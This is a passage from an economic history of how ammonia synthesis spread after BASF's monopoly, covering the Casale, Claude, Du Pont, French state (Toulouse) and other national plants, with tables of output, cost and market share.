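During the 1920s imports grew faster than Japanese production, and production's share of the total supply fell from about 54 percent to about 40 percent. Noguchi's firm and one other still dominated production, and until 1928–29 they charged more than the cost of landing imported sulphate in Japan. Khosla attributes this partly to the slow spread of the technology and the difficulty of diverting supplies from other export markets. Toyo Chisso's royalties and its control over German imports may have contributed.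 In 1931, after the new firms entered, Japanese output exceeded imports for the first time since the war. By 1936 the two older firms' share of production had fallen from between 70 and 90 percent to a little over 40 percent.

Khosla also says that effective alternatives to the Haber-Bosch process did not emerge until the late 1920s. That does not fit his own account of Noguchi's plant, but it fairly describes when most buyers had a real choice.

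BASF eventually changed its licensing policy. In 1925 it merged with other German chemical companies to form I.G. Farben, which both exported nitrogen fertilizer to Japan and licensed its ammonia process there, as the historian Akira Kudo describes in *IG Farben in Japan* (2022). Although I.G. Farben was willing to sell and had long experience, one buyer, the Taki Fertilizer Works, had technical problems and a series of disputes with it before the plant succeeded.

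The formula predicts this change from refusing to selling when buyers can go elsewhere. But Japan was also becoming harder to export to, and German companies generally turned to licensing when they could not sell their goods. So q had risen, but D had also fallen, because I.G. Farben had less to lose from a Japanese plant if it could no longer count on supplying the same customers from Germany.

### Casale's American company

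In the United States, Casale tried to make ammonia as well as license his process. In 1923 he and his backers set up the Ammonia Corporation, which owned his American patents, and the Niagara Ammonia Company, which would make ammonia at Niagara Falls. The plant would demonstrate the process to potential licensees, and its ammonia would avoid the import duty. The main outside backer was Electric Bond & Share, an investment trust that General Electric had founded to finance power companies. It held about a fifth of Niagara Ammonia's shares.

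The company leased a site beside the Hooker Electrochemical works, which had by-product hydrogen to sell. In November 1923 the directors approved $40,356 for 116 electrolytic cells and $45,308 for the electrical equipment to supply them. The machinery began arriving from Italy by ship in December. By July 1924 the plant was making ammonia intermittently.

Frederick Pope, the company's president, gave the directors figures for that first month:

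| July 1924 | Dollars |
|---|---|
| 72,000 pounds of ammonia at 15 cents | 10,800 |
| Hydrogen | About 5,000 |
| Wages | About 4,000 |
| Supplies | 600 |

These items leave about $1,200. Pope expected a monthly profit of about $1,000 before overheads and selling costs, but the company could not yet sell the ammonia. Armour, the meat packer, found that it contained three or four times the permitted amount of water and foreign gases. The Italian representative blamed small amounts of oxygen in the incoming gas, which would combine with hydrogen to form water. A still to purify the ammonia would cost $10,000 to $15,000, or ten to fifteen months of Pope's expected profit. Casale's equipment made ammonia without much trouble, but neither he nor his American partners had learned what refrigeration customers required.

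Pope resigned in November 1924, and on the same day the directors authorized a loan of up to $150,000 at 6 percent. The plant never made more than 8 tons of ammonia a day, though by 1927 its rated capacity was at least 13.

Late in 1925 the price of anhydrous ammonia fell by half. In Pope's July figures, hydrogen had cost about 7 cents per pound of ammonia, so a fall from 15 cents to 7.5 would have left half a cent per pound for all other costs. The actual margin was probably slightly better, since a plant wastes gas while it is starting up. But the plant had no cheap source of hydrogen and was too small to supply farmers at a profit. By March 1926 it owed the Ammonia Corporation $625,000.

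Selling licences went no better. The royalty in 1925 was $5 a ton. In December an associated company, Hydro-Electric Chemical, discussed a reduced rate of at least 0.4 cents per pound of ammonia. One director objected to cutting the price before any customers had refused to pay it. Travis doubts that there were any customers to ask. The figures are puzzling, because 0.4 cents a pound is $8 per ton of 2,000 pounds, more than the old rate. The $5 may have applied to a ton of ammonium sulphate, which takes only about a quarter of a ton of ammonia to make, or someone may have miscopied a figure.

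Casale's American business also competed with free designs from the government laboratory in Washington, whose 3-ton units were often large enough for the refrigeration trade.

### Du Pont buys one process and takes another

Du Pont returned to ammonia early in 1923, after a representative of L'Air Liquide made somewhat exaggerated claims for Claude's process to Fin Sparre, the head of Du Pont's development department. Sparre thought that the high pressure might make Allied Chemical's plant obsolete. A Du Pont party visited Claude's pilot plant at Montereau that October and came away rather disappointed. Claude told them that the process was not fully developed. In the summer of 1924, after Claude had introduced better alloys for the converters, Du Pont bought the exclusive American rights.

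Du Pont also bought National Ammonia, the main American distributor of ammonia for refrigeration. In May 1925 it formed a joint company, Lazote, with L'Air Liquide, which provided a quarter of the capital. Lazote's plant at Belle, West Virginia, opened on 1 April 1926, less than two years after the purchase of the rights.

That was about as fast as Noguchi, but the plant did not run well. The compressors, gas purification, liquefaction equipment and converters all gave trouble, and there were explosions and casualties. In 1927 Belle made about 15 tons of ammonia a day, though it was rated for 25. Du Pont had money, good engineers and a cooperative licensor, and soon had Alfred Larson from the Washington laboratory. But the licensor, L'Air Liquide, had not yet solved all the problems of working at 1,000 atmospheres itself.

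Du Pont became interested in Casale's process because it ran at pressures similar to those Du Pont already used, so the company could keep using its expensive compressors. Du Pont could have asked the Ammonia Corporation for a licence. Instead, in 1926 Lazote sued the Ammonia Corporation and Niagara Ammonia in Buffalo, New York, for infringing Claude's patents, seeking damages and an order to stop the Niagara plant.

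The dispute was mainly over the use of very high pressure, which both inventors claimed in broad terms. Lazote also held a Claude patent, granted in June 1925, for a converter in which the incoming gas cools the outer wall. This closely resembled the design that had made Casale's converter reliable, and Casale had received an American patent for his catalytic apparatus in March 1922. A court might well have found for him, but Niagara Ammonia was deep in debt and dependent on one process, and its side settled in the last week of May 1927. Du Pont got the American rights to Casale's patents and control of the companies that used them.

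Travis thinks Du Pont brought the suit to capture the process, which fits what happened next. On 27 May Du Pont's people replaced the directors. The Niagara plant closed in July and its converters went to Belle. In January 1928 the new directors agreed to put both companies into bankruptcy. But no record of the court proceedings appears to survive, and some of the investors may have been glad of a way out, since they had put in well over half a million dollars and received nothing.

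Buying the patents was probably also cheaper than licensing them. By about 1930 Belle could make 100 tons a day by Casale's process. At the royalty of $5 a ton, this would have cost

100 × 350 × $5 = $175,000 a year

The bankruptcy papers valued the patents at $350,000, equal to two years of such royalties. Du Pont's cost was higher if it had also put new money into the companies, as the Ammonia Corporation's debt of $821,714 to Lazote suggests. Even $821,714 would have been less than five years' royalties.

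Travis goes too far in calling the Claude technology a failure. By his own figures, Du Pont's Belle plant could make about 125 tons a day by Claude's process in 1930, more than by Casale's. Jasper Crane, a Du Pont executive, wrote in 1933 that the company had adapted the "best features" of both processes. Casale's process brought the main early increase in production, and Du Pont's engineers then had two working high-pressure designs to learn from. The company also used its high-pressure equipment to make methanol.

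In the United States, competition among sellers did not give firms a wide choice of licences, because Du Pont acquired the exclusive rights to both the Claude and Casale processes. Other American firms could then get these processes only through Du Pont.

Allied Chemical did not offer its process for licensing either, but former employees took their knowledge elsewhere. Two of them, Louis C. Jones and Charles O. Brown, invented the process of the Nitrogen Engineering Corporation, founded in 1926. Pope joined the new firm after leaving Niagara Ammonia. The firm earned fees by licensing its process, which was better suited to large plants than the government laboratory's.

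### Who bought which process

Casale had the market almost to himself for years, as the dates below show. Claude's converters still had problems in the early 1920s, and Montecatini was only beginning to consider licensing Fauser's process in 1926.

| Process | Country | Buyer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casale | Italy, Romania and former Austria-Hungary | Carburo | 1921 |
| Casale | Japan | Noguchi's Nitchitsu | Contract December 1921; running by about September 1923 |
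| Casale | United States | Niagara Ammonia, then Du Pont | Founded 1923, producing 1924; Du Pont from 1927 |
| Casale | France | Several companies | 1924 |
| Casale | Belgium, Spain and Switzerland | Various companies | 1920s, exact years uncertain |
| Casale | Soviet Union | One site | 1928 |
| Claude | United States | Du Pont | Rights 1924; Belle opened 1926 |
| Claude | Japan | Mitsui | Late 1920s or early 1930s |
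| Fauser | Outside Italy | No known buyer before 1926 | Licensing under consideration in 1926 |
| Nitrogen Engineering | Japan | Sumitomo | Late 1920s or early 1930s |
| Nitrogen Engineering | Soviet Union | The state | About 1930 |

The Casale company's own history, *Ammonia for Life* (Baratto, Bianchi and colleagues, 2021), makes much larger claims. Venkat Pattabathula writes in the foreword that by 1923 more than 15 plants in seven countries were using the process and making about 800,000 tonnes of ammonia a year. The seven include the United States and France, but the American plant made its first ammonia in 1924, and the companies in France bought their licences that year. Among the plants with firm dates, only the Terni works and Noguchi's were running by the end of 1923.

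The tonnage is even less credible. Casale's largest converter in 1923 made 7.5 tons a day, or about 2,700 tons a year, so 800,000 tonnes would have required nearly 300 of them. That amount would also have contained more than five times as much nitrogen as Oppau fixed in 1926–27. Pattabathula then says the process expanded rapidly to a capacity of 320,000 tonnes in 1927, which would be a fall of 60 percent. The later figure is possible, since about 44 of the 20-ton converters then in use could have supplied it. The count of 15 plants may include contracts for plants not yet built.

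## State purchase and state plants

BASF could not easily refuse the French state, whose troops were occupying Oppau. On 11 November 1919, the company agreed to sell its know-how to France. But the state plant at Toulouse did not produce its first ammonia until April 1927, when private firms in France, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States were already making ammonia by other processes.

### Paying for what the market will not build

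In this section, a state plant is one that a government pays for because private investors will not build it at the market price. Suppose imported fertilizer sells for 100 francs and a new domestic plant could make the same amount for 120. To get a private firm to build the plant, the government could put a 20-franc tariff on imports, so that farmers covered the difference, or pay the firm a 20-franc subsidy, so that taxpayers did. In both cases the private owner would still run the plant and would lose money if the cost turned out to be 150. If the government builds the plant itself, it takes on that risk as well.

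Seizure transfers an existing patent or factory but adds no capacity. The American experience had shown that a seized patent was worth little without the know-how to use it.

Governments accepted such losses mainly for the sake of self-sufficiency, meaning the ability to make explosives and grow food when imports stop. France had learned the value of this in 1917, when Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare. The Allies decided to ship finished explosives from America where they could, which cut the volume of deliveries to a twelfth, according to Emptoz, Fauque and Breysse (2018), in *Entre reconstruction et mutations*, a collection that includes Erik Langlinay's history of the Toulouse plant. In May 1917 the war minister, Paul Painlevé, put the cost of making 500 tons of synthetic nitric acid a day at 150 to 280 million francs. Nitric acid is about 22 percent nitrogen, so the programme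 would have supplied

500 × 0.22 × 365 ≈ 40,000 tons of nitrogen a year

or more than four times Oppau's rate in mid-1914. The war ended before the works were finished, but the army still wanted a national supply.

### Article 297 and its limits

Article 297 of the Treaty of Versailles, signed on 28 June 1919, gave the Allied governments rights over German property in their territories, including patents. France could therefore use BASF's French patents without the company's consent. A decree of 15 January 1920 let any firm operating in France apply for a licence to a German-owned French patent. The main ammonia patents were due to expire in 1923 and 1924 anyway.

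French chemists had also learned the main secret, the composition of the catalyst, before the treaty was signed. On 4 June 1919 the chemist Albin Haller wrote in his diary that a French controller at Ludwigshafen had told him what the catalysts contained. The ammonia catalyst was iron with aluminium, close to the recipe American government chemists later used. In April Haller had thought it would not be difficult to demand the process from the Germans.

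The staff at BASF's works passively resisted the French missions, and Gannon (2021), in *La refondation de l'industrie chimique française de l'azote*, writes that the visitors left without the practical skills they needed. Georges Patart, the head of the French army's Powder Service, which made its explosives, explained the problem to the Senate on 4 March 1924. He said that France already had the patents and had bought the way to use them (speech reproduced in Gannon, 2020, *Une nouvelle industrie française face à l'Allemagne*).

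To support this, he told the senators that American and British attempts to use the patents without BASF's help had failed. That was true of Sheffield, but by then Syracuse had been making ammonia for two and a half years. Patart knew this, because in May 1922 he had named Syracuse as a plant that recirculated its gas as Oppau did. (He also named Billingham, which had yet to make any ammonia.) BASF's help could save a buyer time and trouble, but it was not essential.

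### The agreement with BASF

Carl Bosch came to Versailles with the German delegation in 1919. According to a well-known story that Gannon retells, he climbed the wall around the delegation's park at night to meet a French official. He then negotiated secretly with Louis Frossard, a chemist on the commission that inspected German chemical works. Frossard brought in Patart, and Bosch and Patart signed the agreement in November.

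Under the deal, France would pay BASF 5 million francs in two instalments; BASF had asked for 50 million. France would also pay a royalty on each kilogram of nitrogen in the ammonia solution it produced, once output reached 30 tons of nitrogen a day, or about 11,000 tons a year. In return, BASF would hand over its process and know-how, and its chemists and engineers would help build plants in France. The deal also included agreements about markets, according to Meinzer's study of BASF under French occupation, *"Productive Collateral" or "Economic Sense?"* (1998).

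Accounts differ on how long the agreement lasted. Emptoz and colleagues give five years, while Gannon gives 15 years from the day output reached 30 tons. The two figures probably refer to different periods. France seems to have had five years to take up the process, and would then have owed royalties for 15.

The German side kept its factories and its patents, which mattered a great deal in 1919 because France had been calling for the destruction of Germany's arms works. Gannon adds that German firms recovered a half share in their confiscated works in France, though this probably belonged to a separate agreement on dyes. BASF had much more to lose by refusing France than by refusing Du Pont or a Japanese firm, which helps explain why it accepted a tenth of its asking price. France paid for the process, but its soldiers were at BASF's works at the time. In May 1923, during the conflict over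 reparations, French troops occupied the works again and took three of BASF's deputy directors hostage.

The initial price of the know-how was small compared with the cost of the plant. In 1924 parliament voted 200 million francs for Toulouse, 40 times the payment to BASF. Even the 50 million that BASF had wanted would have been only a quarter of that sum.

### Why French firms declined

Patart told the Senate that private industry had asked for the agreement. A group of companies wanted to deal with BASF but could not do so safely while the state held rights over the patents, so the state signed the agreement, intending to pass it on to them. Patart had a motive to spread the blame for an unpopular contract, but Louis Loucheur, the minister for industrial reconstruction, had indeed started a company in May 1919 to bring the large French firms together around BASF's process.

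That alliance soon broke up. Two days before the treaty was signed, the glass and chemicals company Saint-Gobain joined L'Air Liquide in founding the Société de la Grande Paroisse to exploit Claude's process. Saint-Gobain hoped that cheap ammonia would let it break into the soda trade, which it had left to Solvay under an 1889 cartel agreement. Its board spoke of an "empire of the world" in soda and nitrogen. The new company hired Louis Lheure, Patart's predecessor at the Powder Service, as director-general.

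The firms that still favoured BASF's process included the chemical company Kuhlmann, the Lens coal mines and Solvay. In March 1920 Patart met representatives of both camps, and Solvay pulled out a week later. The war minister, André Lefèvre, had meanwhile chosen Toulouse as the site because it was nearly 800 kilometres from the German border. The location suited the army but not a coal company in the north, which would want to make ammonia beside its own coke ovens. Emptoz and colleagues think the state's strategic concerns were probably the main reason the Lens mines left the group.

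The state's reason for wanting the plant therefore made it less attractive to private investors. Kuhlmann and its partners later built ammonia works in the northern coalfields, but they used the Casale and Nitrogen Engineering Corporation processes.

For the next four years, governments could not decide what to do with the agreement. In April 1921, the finance minister, Paul Doumer, said that the state should not use Haber's process to compete with Claude's. *The French Nitrogen Industry during the Interwar Period* (Llopart, 2021) attributes the eventual state plant to French industrialists' refusal to acquire BASF's process.

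### Patart against Lheure

Patart and Lheure, who were friends, argued about costs before the French Society of Civil Engineers in the spring of 1922. Claude had said that his plant recovered 20 percent of the extra energy it used for compression because it did not have to dissolve the ammonia in water. Patart calculated that the figure was 6.6 percent. He accepted the advantage of high pressure but objected to running converters in series without recirculating the gas, which he thought raised the cost of compression by nearly 28 percent.

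The increase would be 28 percent if the plant used only about 78 percent of its gas, since 1/0.78 is 1.28. Claude's 1918 yield suggests that four converters could use about 85 percent, which would make the increase 18 percent. Patart's objection was sound, but he may have overstated the increase.

Lheure accepted the reasoning but reached a different total. He said nitrogen from Claude's process should cost at least 18 percent less than Patart's figure for the Haber process. He also argued that the simpler French process would suit French staff better, and asked the state to stay neutral.

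In the summer of 1924 a government commission that Patart chaired compared the processes, using assumptions that it described as the most favourable to Haber's:

| Process | Cost of installation, million francs | Annual cost, million francs |
|---|---|---|
| Haber | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude | 11.4 | 6.1 |
| Casale | 11.4 | 6.1 |

The estimated annual cost of Claude's process was 17.6 percent below that of Haber's, almost exactly the saving Lheure had claimed. Neither high-pressure process had yet run at the scale planned for Toulouse. Claude's works at Montereau had made 75 tons of ammonia in January 1924, or about 2.4 tons a day.

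### The law of 11 April 1924

Parliament voted for the plant before the commission reported. Raymond Poincaré's government passed the law on 11 April 1924, a few weeks before it lost the elections and seven months before the BASF agreement was due to lapse. The law created the Office National Industriel de l'Azote (ONIA), the National Industrial Nitrogen Office, and spread the 200 million francs over the years 1924 to 1928. The Powder Service would build the plant on land from its gunpowder works at Toulouse.

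Llopart calls ONIA the first French state-owned plant to face market competition. In wartime it would supply the army with nitric acid, and in peacetime it would sell fertilizer as cheaply as possible to curb the private producers' cartel. French farmers had used about 69,000 tons of industrially fixed nitrogen in 1913, but by one estimate they needed 400,000 tons. There was therefore a case for the plant even without a war, but it depended on farmers being willing to buy far more fertilizer than before.

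Patart gave the Senate another reason for using BASF's process. BASF was the only company that had fully worked out how to turn ammonia into urea, a solid fertilizer that he said contained 42 or 43 percent nitrogen. It took about 2.4 tons of urea to deliver a ton of nitrogen, compared with 4.8 tons of ammonium sulphate, and making urea required no imported materials. This was a good argument for buying BASF's urea process, but it left open how the plant should make its ammonia.

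A few months later, the commission chose Casale's process for ammonia synthesis and BASF's for producing and purifying the hydrogen. It had tried to negotiate with Grande Paroisse, but the company wanted a royalty of 2.5 percent on nitrogen for civilian use and the state offered 0.5 percent. A patent adviser had told the commission in 1921 that BASF's earlier patents left Claude with no valid claim to the use of very high pressure, while Casale's way of circulating the gas was new. The state could therefore buy from Casale with little fear of a patent challenge from Claude.

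Gannon, Patart's great-grandson, credits him with making the Haber-Bosch process the national choice. That is true of the 1919 agreement and the 1924 law. But for the synthesis equipment itself, Patart also favoured Casale's design, because its cool outer shell could be made of ordinary steel.

### Toulouse in operation

Relations with BASF deteriorated after the decision. BASF wanted royalties even if the plant did not use its process, refused liability for accidents and would not share later improvements. ONIA gave way on the first two points in October 1924, but contact broke off again in February 1925, even though the state had paid for BASF's know-how.

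Patart, now ONIA's director-general, filled part of the gap with his own inventions. He had set up a company, STEPI, and patented several methods for separating gases. On 4 November 1925 ONIA ordered equipment from STEPI to extract nitrogen from the air and purify hydrogen. The contract's drafters pointed out that they could not demand a guarantee of output because nobody had built such equipment before. Twelve days later Patart resigned as director-general, saying he would be joining companies that might do business or compete with ONIA. He let the state use his patents without charge, and in January 1926 became a technical adviser to Du Pont.

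Toulouse made its first ammonia on 10 April 1927. A year later it was averaging 20.5 tons a day, or about 7,500 tons a year. Emptoz gives these capacities for French works in the late 1920s, probably in tons of ammonia:

| Works | Process | Capacity, tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| ONIA, Toulouse | Casale, with BASF's process for hydrogen | 30,000 |
| Seven private works | Casale | 33,000 |
| Four private works | Claude | 15,500 |

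The Toulouse plant was nearly five times the size of the largest private works using Casale's process, which could make 6,300 tons. But in the spring of 1928 it was running at a quarter of its capacity. If ONIA had spent its full budget, each ton of yearly capacity would have cost about 6,700 francs, and each ton of actual yearly output about 27,000.

Several parts of the plant were faulty. A French unit for removing carbon monoxide absorbed only a quarter of the planned amount because its washing tower was too small. STEPI's equipment was also unsatisfactory. Then a converter tube burst, and in May 1928 ONIA stopped the plant on the advice of Casale's engineers. The remaining tubes passed a test at 1,200 atmospheres, one and a half times the maximum working pressure, but when workers took one apart they found four cracks inside, each about 10 centimetres long. The French steelmaker Marine-Homécourt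 had great difficulty making tubes that met the specification. Grande Paroisse had ordered its tubes from Vickers in Britain and built blast walls around its converters, which ONIA had neglected to do.

In September 1928 the board decided to install a complete BASF synthesis unit as well, and German engineers came to Toulouse to build it. By June 1931, more than eleven years after the agreement with BASF, production was regular. The plant was making 42 tons with only two of its six German converters and without the Casale equipment. Emptoz and colleagues give this as monthly output, but it must be a daily figure, since the plant was already making half as much each day in 1928.

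Most of those years were spent on politics, so the three years from the law to the first ammonia are a fairer measure of how long the engineering had to take. But Noguchi and Du Pont had each needed less than two years after buying a single licensor's design, although Du Pont's plant also ran badly at first.

### Whether several suppliers helped

Having more than one possible seller helped France in negotiations. It could refuse Grande Paroisse's royalty because Casale's process was available, and it could go back to BASF when the first plant ran badly. But combining equipment from several suppliers in one production line slowed Toulouse down. Each stage depended on the one before it, and no supplier was responsible for the whole line. ONIA's engineers, who had never run an ammonia plant, had to make it work themselves.

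Untested equipment was probably a bigger problem than the number of suppliers. Allied Chemical's Syracuse plant had also combined methods from different sources, and Belle ran Claude's and Casale's processes on one site. At Toulouse the worst failures were in parts that nobody had used at full scale or that the manufacturer found hard to make. Emptoz and colleagues blame Patart's haste and overconfidence, and the ministries' weak supervision. The later German unit suggests that ONIA would have done better to buy one complete, proven process in 1924, even at the higher price in the commission's table.

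The Soviet Union wanted both fertilizer and explosives without relying on imports from countries it regarded as hostile. Its government bought Casale's process for a plant at Chernorechye, near Nizhny Novgorod, which began work in 1928. It bought the Nitrogen Engineering Corporation's process for a larger plant at Berezniki in the Urals, which followed in 1932. Because the plants used different foreign designs at separate sites, a problem with one would not necessarily stop production at the other. There is no way to test whether private investors would have built these plants, because the state had left no room for such investors.

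### The Polish and Dutch works

Poland inherited a large cyanamide works at Chorzów from Germany in 1922, when it gained part of Upper Silesia. The works lay close to the new German border. In 1927 the government began building another at Mościce, near Tarnów, further inside the country, and opened it in January 1930. It named the place after President Ignacy Mościcki, a chemist who had worked on fixing nitrogen. The government chose an inland site for the same reason that France chose Toulouse. Mościce appears to have used Fauser's process. Private industry had already brought the technology to Poland, since Emptoz lists it among the countries where works were using Claude's processes by March 1929.

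Defence mattered less in the Netherlands. The Dutch State Mines, a government-owned coal company in the southern province of Limburg, had spare coke-oven gas and began turning the hydrogen in it into ammonia in 1930, apparently also by Fauser's process. Private coal companies in northern France were doing this for the same commercial reason. A private Dutch company, Mekog, also started making ammonia at IJmuiden around 1930. The State Mines' plant belonged to the state because the mines did, and private investors would probably have met the same need without it.

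### Did states cause the spread?

The order in which the plants opened is evidence against the idea that state plants caused ammonia synthesis to spread. Private companies owned the plants at Syracuse, Terni, Montereau, Billingham and Belle, as well as Noguchi's in Japan, and all of them were running by the end of 1926. Among the state plants, Toulouse started in 1927, the first Soviet one in 1928, and the Polish and Dutch ones in 1930. By 1927, a government that wanted an ammonia plant could choose among several processes that private firms were already using.

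However, governments had helped some of those firms earlier. Brunner Mond got its site and a report on Oppau from the British government. Casale and Claude did their first work at companies that made hydrogen for military airships and balloons, and American engineers learned from the failed plant at Sheffield. Wartime spending and the occupation of Oppau therefore did more to start the spread than the state plants of the late 1920s. Some of the private plants would probably have opened later without this help, though Casale and Claude had chosen their designs before anyone could inspect Oppau.

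The case that state plants added capacity the market did not need is stronger. The French writer G. Cadoux, quoted by Gannon, said in 1929 that almost every country was building nitrogen works for its own defence and that this led to considerable overproduction. In France, Toulouse accounted for about 38 percent of the capacity in the table above. Surplus capacity alone does not make a plant a mistake, because one built for wartime may be worth having even if it loses money in peacetime. But Toulouse could not run steadily for its first few years and would have been a poor safeguard if war had come then.

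ONIA also did little to break the private producers' hold on the market. In 1931 it agreed with them to accept a quota of 27 percent of national production. That January, several months before the German converters were running regularly, its board had discussed closing the plant temporarily because too much fertilizer was coming onto the market.

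## When the monopoly ended, by output, cost and profit

BASF was the world's only maker of synthetic ammonia until 8 August 1921, when the plant at Syracuse started up, seven years and eleven months after Oppau opened. Yet in the year to June 1927 German works still made about three-quarters of the world's synthetic ammonia. They had also overtaken Chile as a source of nitrogen after the monopoly ended.

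### The first plant in each country

The table leaves out trial units, such as the Claude unit that reached about a ton a day in November 1920. Counting that unit would put the end of the monopoly nine months earlier.

| Country | First industrial plant | Date | Years after September 1913 | Years after November 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Oppau | September 1913 | 0 | – |
| United States | Syracuse | August 1921 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
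| France | Montereau | 1922 | About 9 | About 3.5 |
| Italy | Terni | September 1922 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Japan | Noguchi's plant | About September 1923 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Britain | Billingham | December 1924 | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| Belgium and Spain | Several | By mid-1927 | Under 14 | Under 9 |
| Soviet Union | Chernorechye | 1928 | About 15 | About 10 |
| Norway | Norsk Hydro | About 1928 | About 15 | About 10 |
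| Poland and Czechoslovakia | Plants using Claude's process | By March 1929 | Under 16 | Under 11 |
| Netherlands | State Mines and Mekog | About 1930 | About 16 | About 11 |

Oppau reached its full 30 tons a day in 1914, according to the International Fertilizer Association (2023). Counting from full production would therefore reduce each figure in the fourth column by up to a year. Either way, the five other large industrial countries in the table all started within three and a half years of one another.

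Britain came last of the five, although it had long experience of making nitrogen fertilizer. In 1922 a survey of the industry, *The Nitrogen Industry* (1922), complained that Britain was the only great power without the means to make synthetic nitrogen compounds at home. One reason may be that it already had plenty of nitrogen from coal. By Ernst's figures, Britain produced 99,800 tons of nitrogen in 1913 and used 54,000. (Ernst's short ton is about 0.91 of a metric ton.)

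BASF's monopoly lasted longer inside Germany than outside it. The first German competitors appeared in about 1927 and 1928, when a cyanamide company at Piesteritz installed Fauser's process and the Mont Cenis plant opened in the Ruhr. Claude's process also had a German user by March 1929, according to a list of plants that Emptoz reproduces. BASF, by then part of I.G. Farben, had therefore been the only producer in Germany for about 14 years, nearly twice as long as it had been the only producer in the world.

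### Germany's share of the world's synthetic ammonia

Ammonia synthesis was the smallest of the three methods of fixing nitrogen from the air in 1913 and by far the largest by 1927. Ernst gives these capacities, in tons of nitrogen a year. The last two columns include works still under construction.

| Process | End of 1913 | End of 1918 | 1927 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric arc | 20,000 | 40,000 | 44,750 |
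| Cyanamide | 66,000 | 350,000 | 315,500 |
| Ammonia synthesis | 7,000 | 330,000 | 979,000 |

Capacity is a poor guide to output. Cyanamide works could fix 315,500 tons in 1927 but were fixing about 174,000, partly because the American government's huge plant at Muscle Shoals stood idle. The next table therefore lists capacity and output separately for synthetic ammonia.

| Date | Measure | World, tons of N | Germany, tons of N | German share |
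|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1913 | Capacity | 7,000 | 7,000 | 100% |
| End of 1918 | Capacity, including works being built | 330,000 | Probably over 320,000 | Over 95% |
| 1920 | Output | Under 147,500 | Nearly all | About 100% |
| 1925 | Output, estimated | 340,000 | 300,000 | Nearly 90% |
| Year to June 1927 | Output | 593,000 | 440,000 | 74% |
| 1927 | Capacity in operation | 722,000 | 500,000 | 69% |
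| 1927 | Capacity in operation or being built | 978,000 | 500,000 to 510,000 | 51 to 52% |

The 1920 and 1925 figures are inexact because Ernst's yearly statistics for Germany combine synthetic ammonia and cyanamide. In 1920 the two came to 147,520 tons, which is an upper limit for German synthetic ammonia. In 1925 they came to about 374,000 tons. German cyanamide works were making about 73,000 tons a year in 1927, and if they made the same in 1925, that leaves roughly 300,000 tons of synthetic nitrogen. The world figure of 340,000 tons is an average of the years ending in June 1925 and June 1926, and the first of those is an estimate. The German share could easily be five percentage points higher or lower.

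Germany's share fell while its output grew very quickly. Its production of fixed nitrogen, including cyanamide, rose from 147,520 tons in 1920 to 206,800 in 1921, even though an explosion wrecked much of the Oppau plant that September. The Syracuse plant, which ended BASF's monopoly, was then producing ammonia at a rate of about 2,600 tons of nitrogen a year, which made almost no difference to world supply.

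Other countries' output became significant in 1925 and 1926. On the estimates above, they made around 40,000 tons of synthetic nitrogen in 1925 and 153,000 in the year to June 1927. Allowing again for 73,000 tons of cyanamide, Germany alone had passed 153,000 tons between 1921 and 1922. By this measure the rest of the world together was about five years behind Germany, and any single country was much further behind. Ernst called England Germany's closest competitor, "if indeed she can be considered as having competition". Billingham could fix 22,000 tons a year in 1927, and all the American plants together could fix 28,500.

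Almost all of the 256,000 tons of capacity that Ernst lists as under construction was outside Germany, and finishing it would have brought the German share down to about half. But the list is not a reliable forecast. It gives the French state plant at Toulouse 57,000 tons of nitrogen a year, while Emptoz puts its capacity at 30,000 tons, probably of ammonia. It also leaves out Billingham's next extension and Norsk Hydro's conversion from the arc process, which would have lowered the German share further, and may leave out enlargements at Leuna, which would have raised it. In 1923 Leuna was making 2,000 tons of ammonium sulphate a day, equal to about 150,000 tons of nitrogen a year. By 1926–27 it was fixing 315,000 tons a year. Germany was still the largest producer in the mid-1930s, but it had less than half of the world's capacity.

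### The largest source of nitrogen

Ernst gives the world's supply of nitrogen from all the main sources for three years ending in June, in tons:

| Source | 1925 | 1926 | 1927 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate | 421,000 | 355,000 | 298,000 |
| By-product ammonia | 302,000 | 330,000 | 341,000 |
| All nitrogen fixed from the air | 495,000 | 641,000 | 807,000 |
| Total | 1,218,000 | 1,326,000 | 1,446,000 |

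Chile supplied more nitrogen than all of Germany's fixation plants until about 1925. In 1926–27, Oppau and Leuna alone supplied nearly 50% more nitrogen than Chile, and more than the world had taken from Chile in 1917, the peak year for nitrate. Germany therefore became the leading source of nitrogen about four years after BASF lost its monopoly.

That growth came mostly from sales within Germany. In 1913 Germany used 260,600 tons of nitrogen and imported 133,200 of them as Chilean nitrate. In 1925 it used 369,000 tons and imported 4,200 from Chile. German producers, including the coke ovens, made 447,000 tons that year and exported about 83,000, or 19 percent. A new plant in Italy or Japan could take export sales from them, but foreign producers had little chance of reaching the German customers who bought the rest.

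### The cost of a ton of nitrogen

Synthesis was cheaper than the other ways of fixing nitrogen from the air. Ernst puts the capital needed for each ton of yearly capacity at $600 for the arc process, $400 for cyanamide, $260 for ammonia made with electrolytic hydrogen and $240 for ammonia made with water gas. At his rate of 18 percent a year for interest, depreciation, taxes and insurance, the annual charge is $108 a ton for the arc process and $43 for synthesis with water gas. This $65 saving excludes the much larger saving in electricity.

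The choice between coke and electricity as a source of hydrogen was closer. By Ernst's figures, the electrolytic plant needed 13,000 more kilowatt-hours per ton of nitrogen, while the water-gas plant needed 3 tons of coke and 11 tons of steam. At $10 per horsepower-year, a low price for power, the extra electricity would cost

13,000 × $10 / (0.746 × 8,760) ≈ $20

Here 0.746 converts horsepower to kilowatts and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. At the Seattle plant's rate of $30 per kilowatt-year, the extra electricity would cost about $45. If coke cost $5 a ton and steam 50 cents (assumed prices), the water-gas plant's coke and steam would cost about $20. A works with exceptionally cheap water power could therefore compete with one that used coke, but most other works could not.

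Leuna was probably still the cheapest large producer in the later 1920s. It stood on a brown-coal field, and its size let it spread the costs of wages and management over some 315,000 tons a year. It also made its sulphate from gypsum, which saved nearly five tons of sulphuric acid per ton of nitrogen. The gypsum came from the company's own mines in the Harz, about 60 miles away, and in 1923 Leuna used 2,300 tons of it a day. Billingham used the same method on a much smaller scale.

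The evidence for Leuna's advantage is indirect, and there is some evidence against it. In 1924 a French government commission estimated that Claude's and Casale's processes would cost about 18 percent less per year than Haber's. Coke-oven owners in northern France and Belgium could also take hydrogen from gas they already had. But the commission was comparing plans for new works of equal size, while Leuna was already running at many times that scale. The estimate therefore does not show that a new French plant with Casale's converters would make cheaper ammonia than Leuna.

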